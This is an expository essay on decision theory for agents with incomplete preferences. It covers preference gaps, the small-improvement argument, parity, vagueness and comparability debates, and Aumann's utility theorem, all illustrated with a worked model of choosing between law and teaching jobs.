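# Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences: representation theorems and choice rules

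## Preferences, lotteries and the completeness axiom

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. For example, someone with job offers from a law firm and a school may be unable to say which she prefers, even if the law firm raises its salary offer slightly. If she had been indifferent between the jobs, we would expect the raise to make her prefer the law firm.

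Standard decision theory includes the completeness axiom: of any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, meaning that it rates that option at least as good. The axiom therefore excludes agents that cannot rank some of their options. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used completeness and a few other axioms to derive the theorem that made expected utility the standard account of choice under risk. Theorists who drop completeness have to work out how much of that account still holds, and what an agent may reasonably choose when it cannot rank its options.

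### Four relations between two options

The notation x ≿ y means that the agent weakly prefers x to y. Most work on incomplete preferences assumes that this relation is a preorder, meaning that it is reflexive (x ≿ x for every option x) and transitive (if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z). Completeness adds that for any x and y, x ≿ y or y ≿ x. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, even transitivity and completeness alone are a contentious account of rational preference, partly because people interpret "preference" in different ways.

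Without completeness there are four ways in which a preorder can relate x and y:

| x ≿ y | y ≿ x | Relation | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for x | x ≻ y |
| no | yes | strict preference for y | y ≻ x |
| yes | yes | indifference | x ~ y |
| no | no | preference gap | x ⋈ y |

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, defines the relations this way and calls the last one incomparability. Completeness means that incomparability never holds.

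Indifference and a gap are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent lacks a strict preference. They can be distinguished by a mild sweetening, which is a small improvement to one of the options. Suppose that x ~ y, and let y⁺ be a slightly improved version of y, so that y⁺ ≻ y. Since y⁺ ≿ y and y ≿ x, transitivity gives y⁺ ≿ x. If x ≿ y⁺ also held, then y ≿ x would give y ≿ y⁺ by transitivity, contradicting y⁺ ≻ y. So y⁺ ≻ x. The argument holds for an improvement of any size.

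If x and y are in a gap, the argument fails at its first step, because y ≿ x is false. The agent may still lack a preference between x and y⁺, or it may prefer y⁺ if the improvement is large enough. So if the lack of preference persists after a sweetening, it must have been a gap. If it disappears, it could have been either a gap or indifference.

### A choice between jobs

Suppose an agent scores jobs on pay and meaning. A law job L scores (6, 2), a teaching job T scores (2, 6), and a plain job M scores (3.5, 3.5). A job's overall value is w × pay + (1 − w) × meaning, where w is the weight on pay. The agent regards every w from 0.3 to 0.7 as reasonable, and it weakly prefers one job to another exactly when the first has at least as high a value at every one of these weights. (Theories that represent preferences by sets of utility functions generalize this rule.) Because a job's value is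 linear in w, any two jobs can be compared by checking only w = 0.3 and w = 0.7.

| Job | Scores | Value at w = 0.3 | Value at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | (6, 2) | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| T | (2, 6) | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| M | (3.5, 3.5) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| L with half a point more pay | (6.5, 2) | 3.35 | 5.15 |
| T with half a point more pay | (2.5, 6) | 4.95 | 3.55 |

At w = 0.3 teaching scores higher than law, 4.8 to 3.2, and at w = 0.7 law scores higher by the same margin. The ranking depends on the weight, so L and T are in a gap. Adding half a point of pay to L changes neither ranking (L scores 3.35 against 4.8 at w = 0.3, and 5.15 against 3.2 at w = 0.7). Adding it to T instead doesn't either (T scores 4.95 against 3.2, then 3.55 against 4.8). M is also in a gap with each of L and T, since its score of 3.5 lies between 3.2 and 4.8.

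The agent prefers the better-paid law job to the original one because it has the higher value at every weight. T is therefore in a gap with both law jobs, even though the agent strictly prefers one to the other. This could not happen with indifference, because if the agent were indifferent between T and each law job, transitivity would make it indifferent between the two law jobs.

The agent still has preferences about many trades. It would give up a point of meaning for 2.34 points of pay and would refuse to do so for 0.42, and it has no preference only at rates in between. A large enough improvement to L would also make the agent prefer it to T. At w = 0.3, the weight least favourable to law, L trails by 1.6 and each point of meaning adds 0.7, so about 2.3 more points of meaning would put L ahead at every weight. Lederman notes that people who think incomplete preferences are rational generally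 expect that a large enough improvement to one of two incomparable options will usually decide the choice. His opening example is more extreme. A consumer has no preference between keeping what she has and gaining four apples at the cost of two oranges, and Lederman at first supposes that she has no preference about any exchange of one fruit for the other. He finds this supposition implausible for many applications and later relaxes it. The job agent would be like this consumer if it admitted every weight from 0 to 1.

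### Lotteries and three axioms

Outcomes are rarely certain, so the theory extends preferences from outcomes to lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The mixture xαy of two lotteries x and y gives x with probability α and y with probability 1 − α, so L½T is a fair coin toss between the law job and the teaching job. At each weight, the job agent can value a lottery by the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. The coin toss is then worth ½ × 3.2 + ½ × 4.8 = 4 at w = 0.3. It is also worth 4 at every other weight, so the agent is indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed job with scores (4, 4).

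Independence is the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. In symbols, for any x, y and z and any α strictly between 0 and 1,

x ≿ y if and only if xαz ≿ yαz.

The argument for independence is that the two mixtures differ only in the event in which the agent gets x or y. In the other event, the agent gets z whichever mixture it chose, so z should have no bearing on the choice. In *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) call independence arguably the central axiom of expected utility theory, but they warn that it isn't plausible for every kind of mixture. Few people's tastes satisfy it when the mixture is a literal one of coffee, milk and sugar. It is plausible when mixing represents uncertainty, because the agent then ends up with only one of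 the ingredients.

Since the axiom holds in both directions, it preserves incomparability as well as rankings. If neither x ≿ y nor y ≿ x, then neither mixture is weakly better than the other. For the job agent, an even chance of L or M is worth 3.35 at w = 0.3 and 4.15 at w = 0.7, while an even chance of T or M is worth 4.15 at w = 0.3 and 3.35 at w = 0.7, so neither is weakly better.

The remaining axioms concern what happens as probabilities become very small. Mixture continuity is the axiom that weak preference is kept in the limit as mixing probabilities converge. McCarthy and colleagues use a compact version of it, which is equivalent to the usual one when independence holds:

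if xαy ≻ z for every α in (0, 1], then y ≿ z.

As α shrinks towards 0, the mixture xαy approaches y. The axiom requires that if the agent prefers xαy to z for every α > 0, then y is at least as good as z. This excludes an agent that ranks options by expected pay and uses meaning only to break ties. Let x = (3, 0), y = (2, 0) and z = (2, 6), where the first number is pay and the second is meaning. Any mixture of x and y with some chance of x has expected pay above 2, so the agent prefers it to z. But y and z offer the same pay, so the agent prefers z to y because z has more meaning.

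The Archimedean axiom is that a strict preference survives mixing in a small enough chance of any third option:

if x ≻ y, then for any z there is some ε > 0 such that x(1 − ε)z ≻ y and x ≻ y(1 − ε)z.

The agent that puts pay first also violates this axiom. It prefers (2, 6) to (2, 0) on the tie-breaker, but any chance, however small, of getting (0, 0) instead of (2, 6) lowers the first job's expected pay below 2 and reverses the preference.

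These two continuity axioms are equivalent for an agent whose preferences are complete and satisfy independence. Under completeness, failing to weakly prefer x to y is the same as strictly preferring y to x, so a condition on the limits of weak preferences is also a condition on strict preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences can fail to weakly prefer x to y without preferring y to x, and the two axioms are no longer equivalent.

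### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences over lotteries that are transitive and complete and satisfy independence and continuity (either axiom will do). Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that for all lotteries p and q

p ≿ q if and only if the expected value of u under p is at least its expected value under q.

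The function u is unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, much as temperature is.

The textbook proof in *Preferences and Utility* uses completeness to assign each outcome a utility. Let B be the best outcome and W the worst, and let BpW be the lottery that gives B with probability p and W otherwise. By independence, the agent prefers lotteries with a higher p. For any outcome x and any p, completeness guarantees that the agent prefers x, prefers BpW, or is indifferent. If it prefers x at one value of p, it also does so at every lower value, and if it prefers the lottery, it also does so at every higher value. Each comparison therefore narrows the range of probabilities still in doubt, and repeated subdivision converges on a single p. Continuity ensures that the agent is indifferent between x and BpW at this p, which is u(x). Independence then allows every outcome in a lottery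 to be replaced by the BpW that the agent finds equally good. This reduces the lottery to one overall chance of B, which is the expected value of u, and the agent prefers whichever lottery gives the greater chance.

The search can fail for the job agent. Let B be a job with scores (10, 10) and W one with (0, 0), so that the lottery BpW is worth 10p at every weight. L is worth between 3.2 and 4.8, depending on the weight. The agent prefers the lottery to L when p is at least 0.48, and prefers L when p is at most 0.32. In between, it cannot rank the two, so the subdivision stalls because neither half of the range can be ruled out. No p makes the agent indifferent, so L has no utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. M does have one, because it is worth 3.5 at every weight and the agent is indifferent at exactly p = 0.35.

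Replacing L's single number with the two ends of its range, 0.32 and 0.48, does not repair the theorem, because T has the same range. The agent is indifferent between L and an exact copy of L but has a preference gap between L and T, and the pairs of numbers are identical in both cases. The range does not show which weights favour which job, and a representation that keeps this information needs a family of utility functions.

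### Early doubts about completeness

In the 1953 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern called it "very dubious" whether an idealization that includes completeness is appropriate or even convenient (quoted by McCarthy and colleagues). They also considered replacing the single utility number with a list of numbers, but did not develop the idea.

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, also considered leaving some pairs of options unranked. Yang Liu recounts that Savage was tempted to do so because it would express feelings of indecision that people are reluctant to identify with indifference. Savage guessed that the idea would prove "a blind alley", but allowed that only an enthusiastic attempt could show whether it was.

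Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) made that attempt for lotteries. Aumann thought all the axioms of utility theory inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but completeness was the only one he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a standard for rational preferences. Some comparisons, he argued, concern highly hypothetical situations that a person will never face, and she may feel unable to reach an honest decision about them. Others are so complex that she would rather not decide. She may also have only rough preferences. Aumann imagined someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefers the lottery when the odds are reversed, and is unwilling to fix the break-even point more precisely. Like the job agent comparing L with BpW, this person has a preference at each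 end of the scale but none in the middle.

How much these reasons prove depends partly on what a preference is. Lederman, drawing on work by the economist Michael Mandler, distinguishes preference as a psychological attitude from preference as a summary of what a person chooses. On the first reading, preferences can plainly be incomplete, because a person can lack the relevant attitudes. On the second, completeness holds almost automatically, because a person who has to take one of two options will take one. Whether any pattern of choices could reveal incomplete preferences is then a separate question.

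Some of Aumann's reasons are also stronger than others. Hypothetical and complex comparisons may go unranked only because nobody has yet thought them through. A defender of completeness can accept this and still hold that a rational person's preferences would be complete after enough reflection. This reply works less well against the cocoa drinker, who has thought about the case and may know everything there is to know about cocoa, coffee and tea. If more reflection would not produce a break-even point, then either the point exists and she cannot find it, or it does not exist.

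## What a preference gap is: incommensurability, parity or vagueness

Philosophers have given four main accounts of people like Aumann's cocoa drinker, who have thought a comparison through and still have no break-even point. Joseph Raz holds that the options are incommensurable, meaning that one is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as the other. Ruth Chang agrees that none of these three relations holds, but thinks there is a fourth that does, which she calls parity. John Broome holds that it is vague which option is better. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl hold that one of the two is always at least as good as the other, even when it is hard to say which.

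These philosophers write mostly about which option is better, and less about which one someone prefers. Betterness and preference have the same structure, with "at least as good as" in place of ≿, and someone who thinks neither of two jobs is better will often have no preference between them. But someone's preference can differ from their judgment of which is better, since two people might agree that neither job is better while one of them prefers the job in law.

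### The small-improvement argument

All four accounts respond to one argument. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, trace it to Ronald de Sousa, who used it in 1974 against the completeness axiom. Raz later applied it to value. In Chang's version, someone judges that a career as a clarinettist is neither better nor worse than a career as a lawyer. Adding ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary improves that career slightly, but it doesn't seem to make it better than the legal one. In general form, with x⁺ as the improved version of x, the premises are:

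1. Neither x nor y is better than the other.
2. x⁺ is better than x.
3. x⁺ is not better than y.

So x and y are not equally good. If they were, anything better than x would also be better than y, just as slightly improving one of two options breaks an agent's indifference between them. Raz called this insensitivity to improvements the "mark of incommensurability", as Francis and Gustafsson (2025) note in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.

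The job agent from the previous section gives a simple model of a preference gap. A plain job that scores s on both pay and meaning is worth s at every weight, while the teaching job T is worth between 3.2 and 4.8, depending on the weight. Plain jobs that score 3.2 or less rank below T, and those that score 4.8 or more rank above it. A plain job in between is in a gap with T, and raising its score from 3.5 to 3.6 leaves it there.

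Premise 2 is the hardest to deny. It follows from Strong Pareto, the principle that if one thing is better than another on some dimension and at least as good on the rest, it is better overall. Hedden and Muñoz defend this principle against recent counterexamples in *Dimensions of Value*, and the clarinettist's extra ten dollars is a very clear instance of it.

The case for premise 1 rests on trade-offs. John Maynard Keynes gave an early example in 1921, about probability. He compared three generalizations, one based on more experiments, one on experiments that varied the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and one wider in scope. He thought there was "no answer" to which was most probable on its evidence. Similarly, to call the law job better than the teaching job, we need a rate of exchange between pay and meaning, and neither the jobs nor the meaning of "better" seems to determine one.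 On Raz's view, where there is no such rate, there is no fact about which career is better, and no fact that they are equal. Premise 3 then has the same support as premise 1, since ten dollars does not supply the missing rate.

### Could the chooser merely be ignorant?

An opponent can accept that we are unable to say which career is better but hold that one of them is, perhaps because there is a correct rate of exchange that we don't know. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls this view epistemicism and describes it as a minority position. Wang's counterexample is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. The choice would have stayed hard even if he could have predicted exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, makes a similar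 point about Mira, who loves both marbles and matchsticks for different reasons. She has no preference between keeping two marbles and trading them for four matchsticks, and still has none when the offer rises to five. Lederman doubts that more thought or a few years with an analyst would uncover a hidden preference in cases like hers.

These examples show that the difficulty isn't ignorance about outcomes. They are weaker evidence against the view that the student doesn't know the correct weights, because he couldn't learn them from any forecast of outcomes.

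A small improvement also fails to separate ignorance from incommensurability. Suppose there is one correct weight on pay, between 0.3 and 0.7, and the job agent doesn't know it. The law job L is better than T if the weight is above 0.5. With half a point more pay, L is better if the weight is above about 0.47, so the raise changes the true ranking only if the correct weight lies between those two values. If the agent thinks every weight in the range equally likely, the raise moves her confidence that L is better from 50% to about 57%. She would still be unsure which job is better, as she would if there were no fact to know.

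An agent who is only ignorant of the correct weight, and who handles this uncertainty like any other, would average over the possible weights. The average is 0.5, at which L and T are both worth 4 and the better-paid law job is worth 4.25. She should then prefer the better-paid job to T, even though she is unsure that it is better. If she still has no preference, she isn't treating the weight as an unknown quantity with ordinary probabilities. The epistemicist can reply that people have no precise probabilities for the weight, but this only moves the incompleteness from the agent's preferences to her beliefs.

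### Chang's fourth relation

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument's conclusion that none of the three standard relations holds between the options. To infer that they are incomparable, one also needs what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, the claim that if two things are comparable, then one is better or they are equally good. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), Chang argues that this is a substantive claim about what kinds of comparison there are, not part of the meaning of "incomparable". On her view, two items on a par differ in value, unlike two equally good items, but the difference favours neither.

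Chang has a practical reason for treating parity as a form of comparability. She argues that a choice can be justified only if the alternatives are comparable, so widespread incomparability would leave many important decisions without justification. If careers in music and law were on a par, someone could be justified in choosing the clarinet over the law even though neither career is better.

Her chaining argument, from *The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002), is meant to show that the options are comparable. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) reconstructs it as follows. Suppose that Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, nor equally creative. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an awful sculptor, so he is comparable with Talentlessi. A chain of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in a single respect.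 By Chang's Small Unidimensional Difference Principle, such a small difference cannot turn comparability into incomparability, so Mozart is also comparable with the second sculptor, the third, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since none of the three standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be a fourth.

Elson objects that the argument has the same form as a sorites. Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so someone with £1,000,000 is not rich. This reasoning fails because "rich" is vague. Chang anticipated the comparison and argued that cases like Mozart and Michelangelo are not borderline cases of "more creative". Elson replies that Mozart and Michelangelo may be definitely incomparable, with vagueness only about where in the chain the incomparability begins. The principle would then seem true at each step for the same reason that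 the step about the extra pound does. If "comparable with Mozart" is precise instead, Elson argues, the principle either begs the question or has no force against someone who believes in incomparability. *Parity and Comparability* (Andersson 2016) raises a related concern.

Elson's diagnosis fits the job model well. If we start with a plain job that scores (3, 3) and alternately raise its pay and its meaning by a hundredth of a point, T is better at first. Near a score of 3.2 the two jobs can no longer be ranked, which Chang's principle rules out. A sharp boundary there looks implausible, but so does the claim that 0.7 is a reasonable weight and 0.701 is not. It is easier to believe that the range of reasonable weights has vague limits than that there is a new value relation. So parity remains possible, but the chaining argument does not establish it.

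### Broome and the collapsing principle

Broome goes further and argues that every case between "worse" and "better" is borderline. On this account, one of the standard relations definitely holds between L and T, but it is indeterminate which. Some acceptable ways of weighing pay against meaning make L better and some make T better, just as a man with thinning hair counts as bald under some acceptable definitions and not under others.

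His argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle. In Dorr and colleagues' version, for any adjective F that admits of degrees, if y is not more F than x, and it is not determinately false that x is more F than y, then x is more F than y. The idea is that this asymmetry between the two comparisons is enough to make x more F.

Broome argues that there is no zone of plain jobs definitely incomparable with T, because "better" is vague. Suppose there were such a zone, with a vague upper edge. Consider a job at that edge, with a score near 4.8, so that it is indeterminate whether the job is better than T. It is false that T is better than this job, because that is already false of worse jobs lower in the zone. By the collapsing principle, the job is therefore better than T, which contradicts the assumption that this was indeterminate. The same reasoning applies to every job at either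 edge, so a zone of definite incomparability must have sharp edges, which the vagueness of "better" rules out.

Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome that these cases involve vagueness, but they think the collapsing principle is false. They imagine a sculptor soldering a bronze crown onto a statue. Halfway through, it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. Let b be the original bronze and b⁺ the original bronze plus the crown. It is then indeterminate whether the statue is heavier than b, but false that b is heavier than the statue. By the collapsing principle, the statue is heavier than b. The same reasoning shows that b⁺ is heavier than the statue. The statue would then contain some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd. Without the principle, Broome has no argument against a definite zone of incomparability with vague edges, the position Elson used against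 Chang.

Broome's account may be right even though this argument for it fails. The small-improvement argument doesn't refute it, and Chang concedes in a later paper that the small-improvement argument on its own is consistent with vagueness. Her separate case against vagueness appeals to what she calls resolutional remainder. She argues that when someone is a borderline case of "bald", we can stipulate an answer and nothing further is in dispute, whereas stipulating that the clarinet career is better leaves open how the two careers really compare.

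Dorr and colleagues question whether hard comparisons are special in this way. Take a sequence of careers that improves overall but alternates between two kinds, such as law and music, so that neighbours always seem neither better nor worse than each other. It seems wrong to call one career good and deny that its neighbour is. But if this holds for every neighbouring pair, then the first career is good if the last one is. This problem plainly comes from the vagueness of "good", yet we are just as reluctant to settle these judgments by stipulation as we are to settle the comparative ones. Chang's test therefore seems to detect how much we care about the answer as much as the absence of vagueness.

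### The defence of comparability

Dorr and colleagues defend Comparability, a general principle about comparative expressions. According to this principle, if two things are each at least as F as themselves, then either the first is at least as F as the second or the second is at least as F as the first. The condition excludes questions such as whether the square root of two is taller than the Eiffel Tower.

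Dorr and colleagues base one argument for Comparability on everyday inferences. From "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's", people infer that Kyle's paper is better, without first checking whether the papers' merits are so different that they are incomparable. If they were, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. The inference seems equally good with "funny", "beautiful" or an invented adjective. Dorr and colleagues argue that the best explanation is that the inference is valid, provided both things can be assessed in the relevant respect, and this requires Comparability.

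A further argument starts from another inference that seems valid: if x is good and y is not good, then x is better than y. They call this pattern Strong Monotonicity. Suppose that some clarinet career is good, that the same career with ten dollars less is not good, and that a law career is incomparable with both. If the law career is good, it is better than the lower-paid clarinet career. If it isn't good, the higher-paid clarinet career is better than it. Either way it is comparable with one of them, contrary to the assumption. So no career can be incomparable with both if one is good and the other isn't. But the small-improvement argument seems to show that, for any two clarinet careers ten dollars apart, some career is incomparable with both. If it does, then no ten-dollar cut can turn a good clarinet career into one that isn't good, so either all such careers are good or none are.

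A defender of incomparability could respond that it disappears at the boundary between good careers and the rest. This seems arbitrary, and Dorr and colleagues point out that the same argument applies to "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", so there would have to be many such boundaries. The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Carlson and Risberg (2025) reply to these arguments in *In defense of value incomparability* and defend the possibility of incomparability.

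The job model shows how the inference could fail. Suppose that a job is good if it is worth at least 4 at every weight. A plain job that scores (4, 4) is good. T is not, because it is worth only 3.2 when the weight on pay is 0.7. But the plain job isn't better than T, because T is worth 4.8 when the weight is 0.3. A job that isn't good may fall short of 4 at every weight or only at some. The inference holds for jobs that fall short at every weight, which might explain its appeal if people usually hear "not good" as "definitely not good". Dorr and colleagues anticipate explanations like this one. They point out that we don't hear "not one of the worst films" as meaning "rather a good film", yet the corresponding inference seems just as compelling.

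They must also explain why the premises of the small-improvement argument seem true. They suggest that "neither career is better" often means only that neither is definitely better, much as one might say that a man with thinning hair is neither bald nor not bald. They add that the standard of comparison may shift during the argument. If the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to reply that one of them would then be ahead if she had taught one more class, because the chair was using a coarse standard that ignores such differences. Premises 1 and 3 are true by a coarse standard and premise 2 is true by a fine one, but all three are not true by any single standard.

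This is a strong case about the English word "better", and it shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims that two careers are incomparable in value. It is less clear that it settles what preferences are like. In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues assume Comparability and use it to defend other controversial conclusions, including that preferences are complete. But if preferences are psychological attitudes, the grammar of "prefers" is not enough to show that an agent has such an attitude about every pair of options.

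### Permissible preferences

Wlodek Rabinowicz's model allows for both parity and incomparability. It uses a set of permissible preference orderings, the ways someone could fittingly rank the options. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and they are equally good if every permissible ordering is indifferent between them. They are on a par if some permissible ordering ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. They are incomparable if every permissible ordering leaves a gap between them. Parity in this model is a pattern in permissible preferences, whereas in *Parity* (Chang 2016) it is a relation that cannot be explained in other terms.

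The model predicts that parity persists after small improvements. If each weight from 0.3 to 0.7 gives one permissible ordering, then it is permissible to prefer L to T or T to L, both before and after the half-point raise.

Dorr and colleagues object to how the model treats ties. Suppose the permissible weights ran only from 0.3 to 0.5. T would be worth more than L at every weight except 0.5, where both are worth 4. One could then permissibly prefer T or be indifferent, but not prefer L. On Rabinowicz's analysis, T is at least as good as L and L is not at least as good as T, but T isn't better, because indifference is permissible. Dorr and colleagues reject the analysis because they think "better" means "at least as good, and not the other way round". Rabinowicz seems willing to accept the consequence. One could avoid it by using the job agent's rule, on which T is better if it is worth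 at least as much at every weight and more at some, but then someone could be permissibly indifferent between two options when one is better.

### Three ways to read the job agent's weights

The job agent's range of weights fits several of these accounts equally well, because the arithmetic doesn't determine what a weight stands for.

Each weight might give a permissible ranking, as in Rabinowicz's model. A person whose own weight is 0.6 then prefers L to T and has no preference gap. The range covers the weights that people may adopt, so her preferences can be complete even though neither job is better.

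Each weight might instead be one acceptable way of making a vague ranking precise. At every weight, one of the two jobs is worth at least as much as the other, so it is definitely true that one is at least as good, although there is no definite answer to which. Completeness therefore holds on this reading. Strong Monotonicity also holds, because if a job is good when it is worth at least 4, then at any single weight a good job is worth more than one that isn't. T is then a borderline case of a good job, and the counterexample above no longer works.

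On the remaining reading, the agent has two motives and no precise way of trading them off. Francis and Gustafsson describe someone who could become a lawyer or a poet. Money favours the law, fulfilment favours poetry, and the two considerations together are indecisive. The range contains the rates of exchange at which neither motive clearly outweighs the other. Here the preferences themselves are incomplete, and someone could have them without any view about which job is better.

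The difference matters when the agent makes more than one choice. Suppose she gives up the better-paid law job for T, and later gives up T for the original law job. She ends up with less pay and no more meaning. The first exchange is acceptable only if the weight on pay is at most about 0.47, and the second only if it is at least 0.5. On the permissible-ranking reading, no single ordering allows both exchanges, so she must have changed her ranking in between. If the ranking is vague, she has definitely made a mistake, because at every weight at least one exchange was for the worse, but there may be no fact about which exchange was the mistake. If her motives are divided, she had no preference against either exchange when she made it, so any criticism must apply to the two exchanges together.

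The reading also affects how she should assess gambles. An agent with divided motives can ask separately which gamble does better on pay and which does better on meaning. Francis and Gustafsson use this method to compare gambles whose outcomes are in a preference gap.

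## Aumann's theorem: one utility function that respects the preferences

The job agent has many definite preferences despite the gaps in them. In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that, under weak conditions, one utility function can respect all the preferences of such an agent. The function assigns each outcome a single number, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but the numbers carry less information.

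### The axioms and the result

Aumann modelled the theory on von Neumann and Morgenstern's but did not assume that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries. The preferences form a preorder and satisfy independence. They also satisfy a weak continuity condition:

if xαy ≻ z for every α in (0, 1], then it is not the case that z ≻ y.

If the agent prefers all these mixtures to z, the condition requires that it not prefer z to y. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, states the contrapositive. If the agent prefers z to y, then no x is so good that the agent would prefer to z every mixture of x and y that gives x a positive chance, however small.

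Mixture continuity starts from the same assumption but concludes that y ≿ z, which is stronger because it also rules out a gap between y and z. McCarthy and colleagues point out that Aumann regarded it as too strong for his purposes. When preferences are complete, the two conditions are equivalent, since an agent that doesn't prefer z to y must weakly prefer y to z.

A more cautious version of the job agent satisfies weak continuity but violates mixture continuity. Suppose it prefers one job to another only if the first is worth strictly more at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. The teaching job T is worth 4.8 at w = 0.3 and less at higher weights, so the agent has a gap between T and a plain job scoring (4.8, 4.8). It prefers any mixture of the plain job and a (10, 10) job to T, however small the chance of the (10, 10) job. Mixture continuity then requires it to weakly prefer the plain job to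 T, which it doesn't. Weak continuity requires only that it not prefer T to the plain job, and this holds because of the gap.

Aumann's theorem concerns lotteries over a finite number of outcomes. If the preferences satisfy the axioms above, there is a function u, whose value for a lottery is the expected value of its outcomes, such that

x ≻ y implies u(x) > u(y), and x ~ y implies u(x) = u(y).

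Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, calls such a function an Aumann utility.

The converse fails. If u(x) > u(y), the agent doesn't prefer y and isn't indifferent, but it may prefer x or have a gap between the two. Likewise, if u(x) = u(y), the agent may be indifferent or have a gap. If the preferences are complete, there are no gaps, so the converse also holds and we recover von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

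### The cone of improvements

The proof is easiest to see geometrically. The job agent values a lottery by its expected scores, so we can plot each lottery as a point in a plane, with pay on the horizontal axis and meaning on the vertical one. An arrow then represents the change from one lottery to another. Half a point more pay is the arrow (0.5, 0), whether it starts from the law job or the teaching job.

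Independence implies that if an arrow is an improvement somewhere, it is an improvement everywhere. Suppose that x ≿ y and that the arrow from y′ to x′ equals the arrow from y to x. Then x − y = x′ − y′, so x + y′ = x′ + y, and the mixtures x½y′ and x′½y are the same lottery. By independence, mixing both sides of x ≿ y with y′ gives x½y′ ≿ y½y′, which is the same as x′½y ≿ y′½y. Independence also lets us remove the common ingredient y, so x′ ≿ y′.

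The improving arrows form a convex cone, meaning that lengthening, shortening or adding them gives other improving arrows. Independence implies that going part of the way from y to x is an improvement, and transitivity implies that making one improvement after another is too. It follows that x ≿ y exactly when x − y lies in the cone, which McCarthy and colleagues use throughout their proofs.

For the job agent, an arrow (a, b) is an improvement if 0.3a + 0.7b ≥ 0 and 0.7a + 0.3b ≥ 0. These inequalities describe a wedge of about 136 degrees whose edges point along (7, −3) and (−3, 7). Along the first edge, the agent gives up three points of meaning for seven of pay, and along the second, three points of pay for seven of meaning. The arrows that make things worse form an identical wedge pointing the opposite way. Between the two lie two narrower wedges of about 44 degrees each, whose arrows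 connect options the agent can't rank against each other. The arrow from L to T, (−4, 4), runs down the middle of one of these.

If the agent's preferences were complete, every arrow or its opposite would be an improvement, so the cone would fill at least half the plane. Gaps in the preferences make the cone narrower.

### The separating line

A linear utility function u divides the plane with a straight line through the origin. Arrows on one side raise u, arrows on the other side lower it, and arrows along the line leave u unchanged. For an Aumann utility, every strict improvement must lie on the side that raises u.

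The function w × pay + (1 − w) × meaning gives the wedge's two edges the values 10w − 3 and 7 − 10w. Both values are positive exactly when w is strictly between 0.3 and 0.7, and then every other arrow in the wedge has a positive value too. The functions with w in this range are the job agent's only Aumann utilities, apart from changes of zero point and unit. At w = 0.5, the arrows with value zero lie on the diagonal where one point of pay is traded for one point of meaning, and the whole wedge is on one side of that line.

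The endpoint weights fail because they make the line run along an edge of the wedge. The arrow from T to the plain (4.8, 4.8) job is (2.8, −1.2), which points along (7, −3). The original job agent prefers the plain job because it is worth as much as T at w = 0.3 and more at every higher weight. But the function with w = 0.3 gives both jobs 4.8, so it does not represent this strict preference.

Weak continuity guarantees that in finitely many dimensions there is a line, or a plane in higher dimensions, that avoids this problem. Because the space has finitely many dimensions, we can choose a finite number of the linear functions that never fall along an improvement and write all the others as linear combinations of them. Let u be the sum of the chosen functions, and suppose u is zero on some strict improvement d. None of the chosen functions is negative on d, so each must be zero there, and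 so must all the others. They are therefore all zero on −d too, so −d is in the cone or on its boundary. If r is an arrow in the interior of the cone, then −d plus any positive amount of r is a strict improvement. By weak continuity, d can't be a strict improvement, which contradicts the assumption.

The agent that puts pay first and uses meaning only to break ties shows why the axiom is necessary. Its improvements are all the arrows that raise pay, plus those that raise meaning and leave pay unchanged. Every line except the vertical one has improvements on both sides, and the vertical line contains the improvements in meaning alone. So this agent has no Aumann utility. It violates weak continuity for the same reason that it violates mixture continuity.

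Herzberg extends the theorem to some agents of this kind by replacing the number with a list. Suppose one job pays 3, several others pay 2 and differ in meaning, and the agent prefers any chance of the better-paid job to none. A lottery that gives the better-paid job with probability p receives the pair (p, (1 − p)v), where v is the Aumann utility of what it gives otherwise. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery's pair has a higher first number, or the same first number and a higher second number. This too is a one-way representation. Herzberg's historical example is Pascal's wager, in which any chance of salvation outweighs every finite gain.

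### Infinitely many outcomes

The proof used finite dimension to choose a finite set of functions and to find an arrow in the interior of the cone. With infinitely many outcomes, either step can fail. Kannai (1963), *Existence of a utility in infinite dimensional partially ordered spaces*, gave a preference order with no utility on a space of countably infinite dimension, along with necessary and sufficient conditions for a utility to exist.

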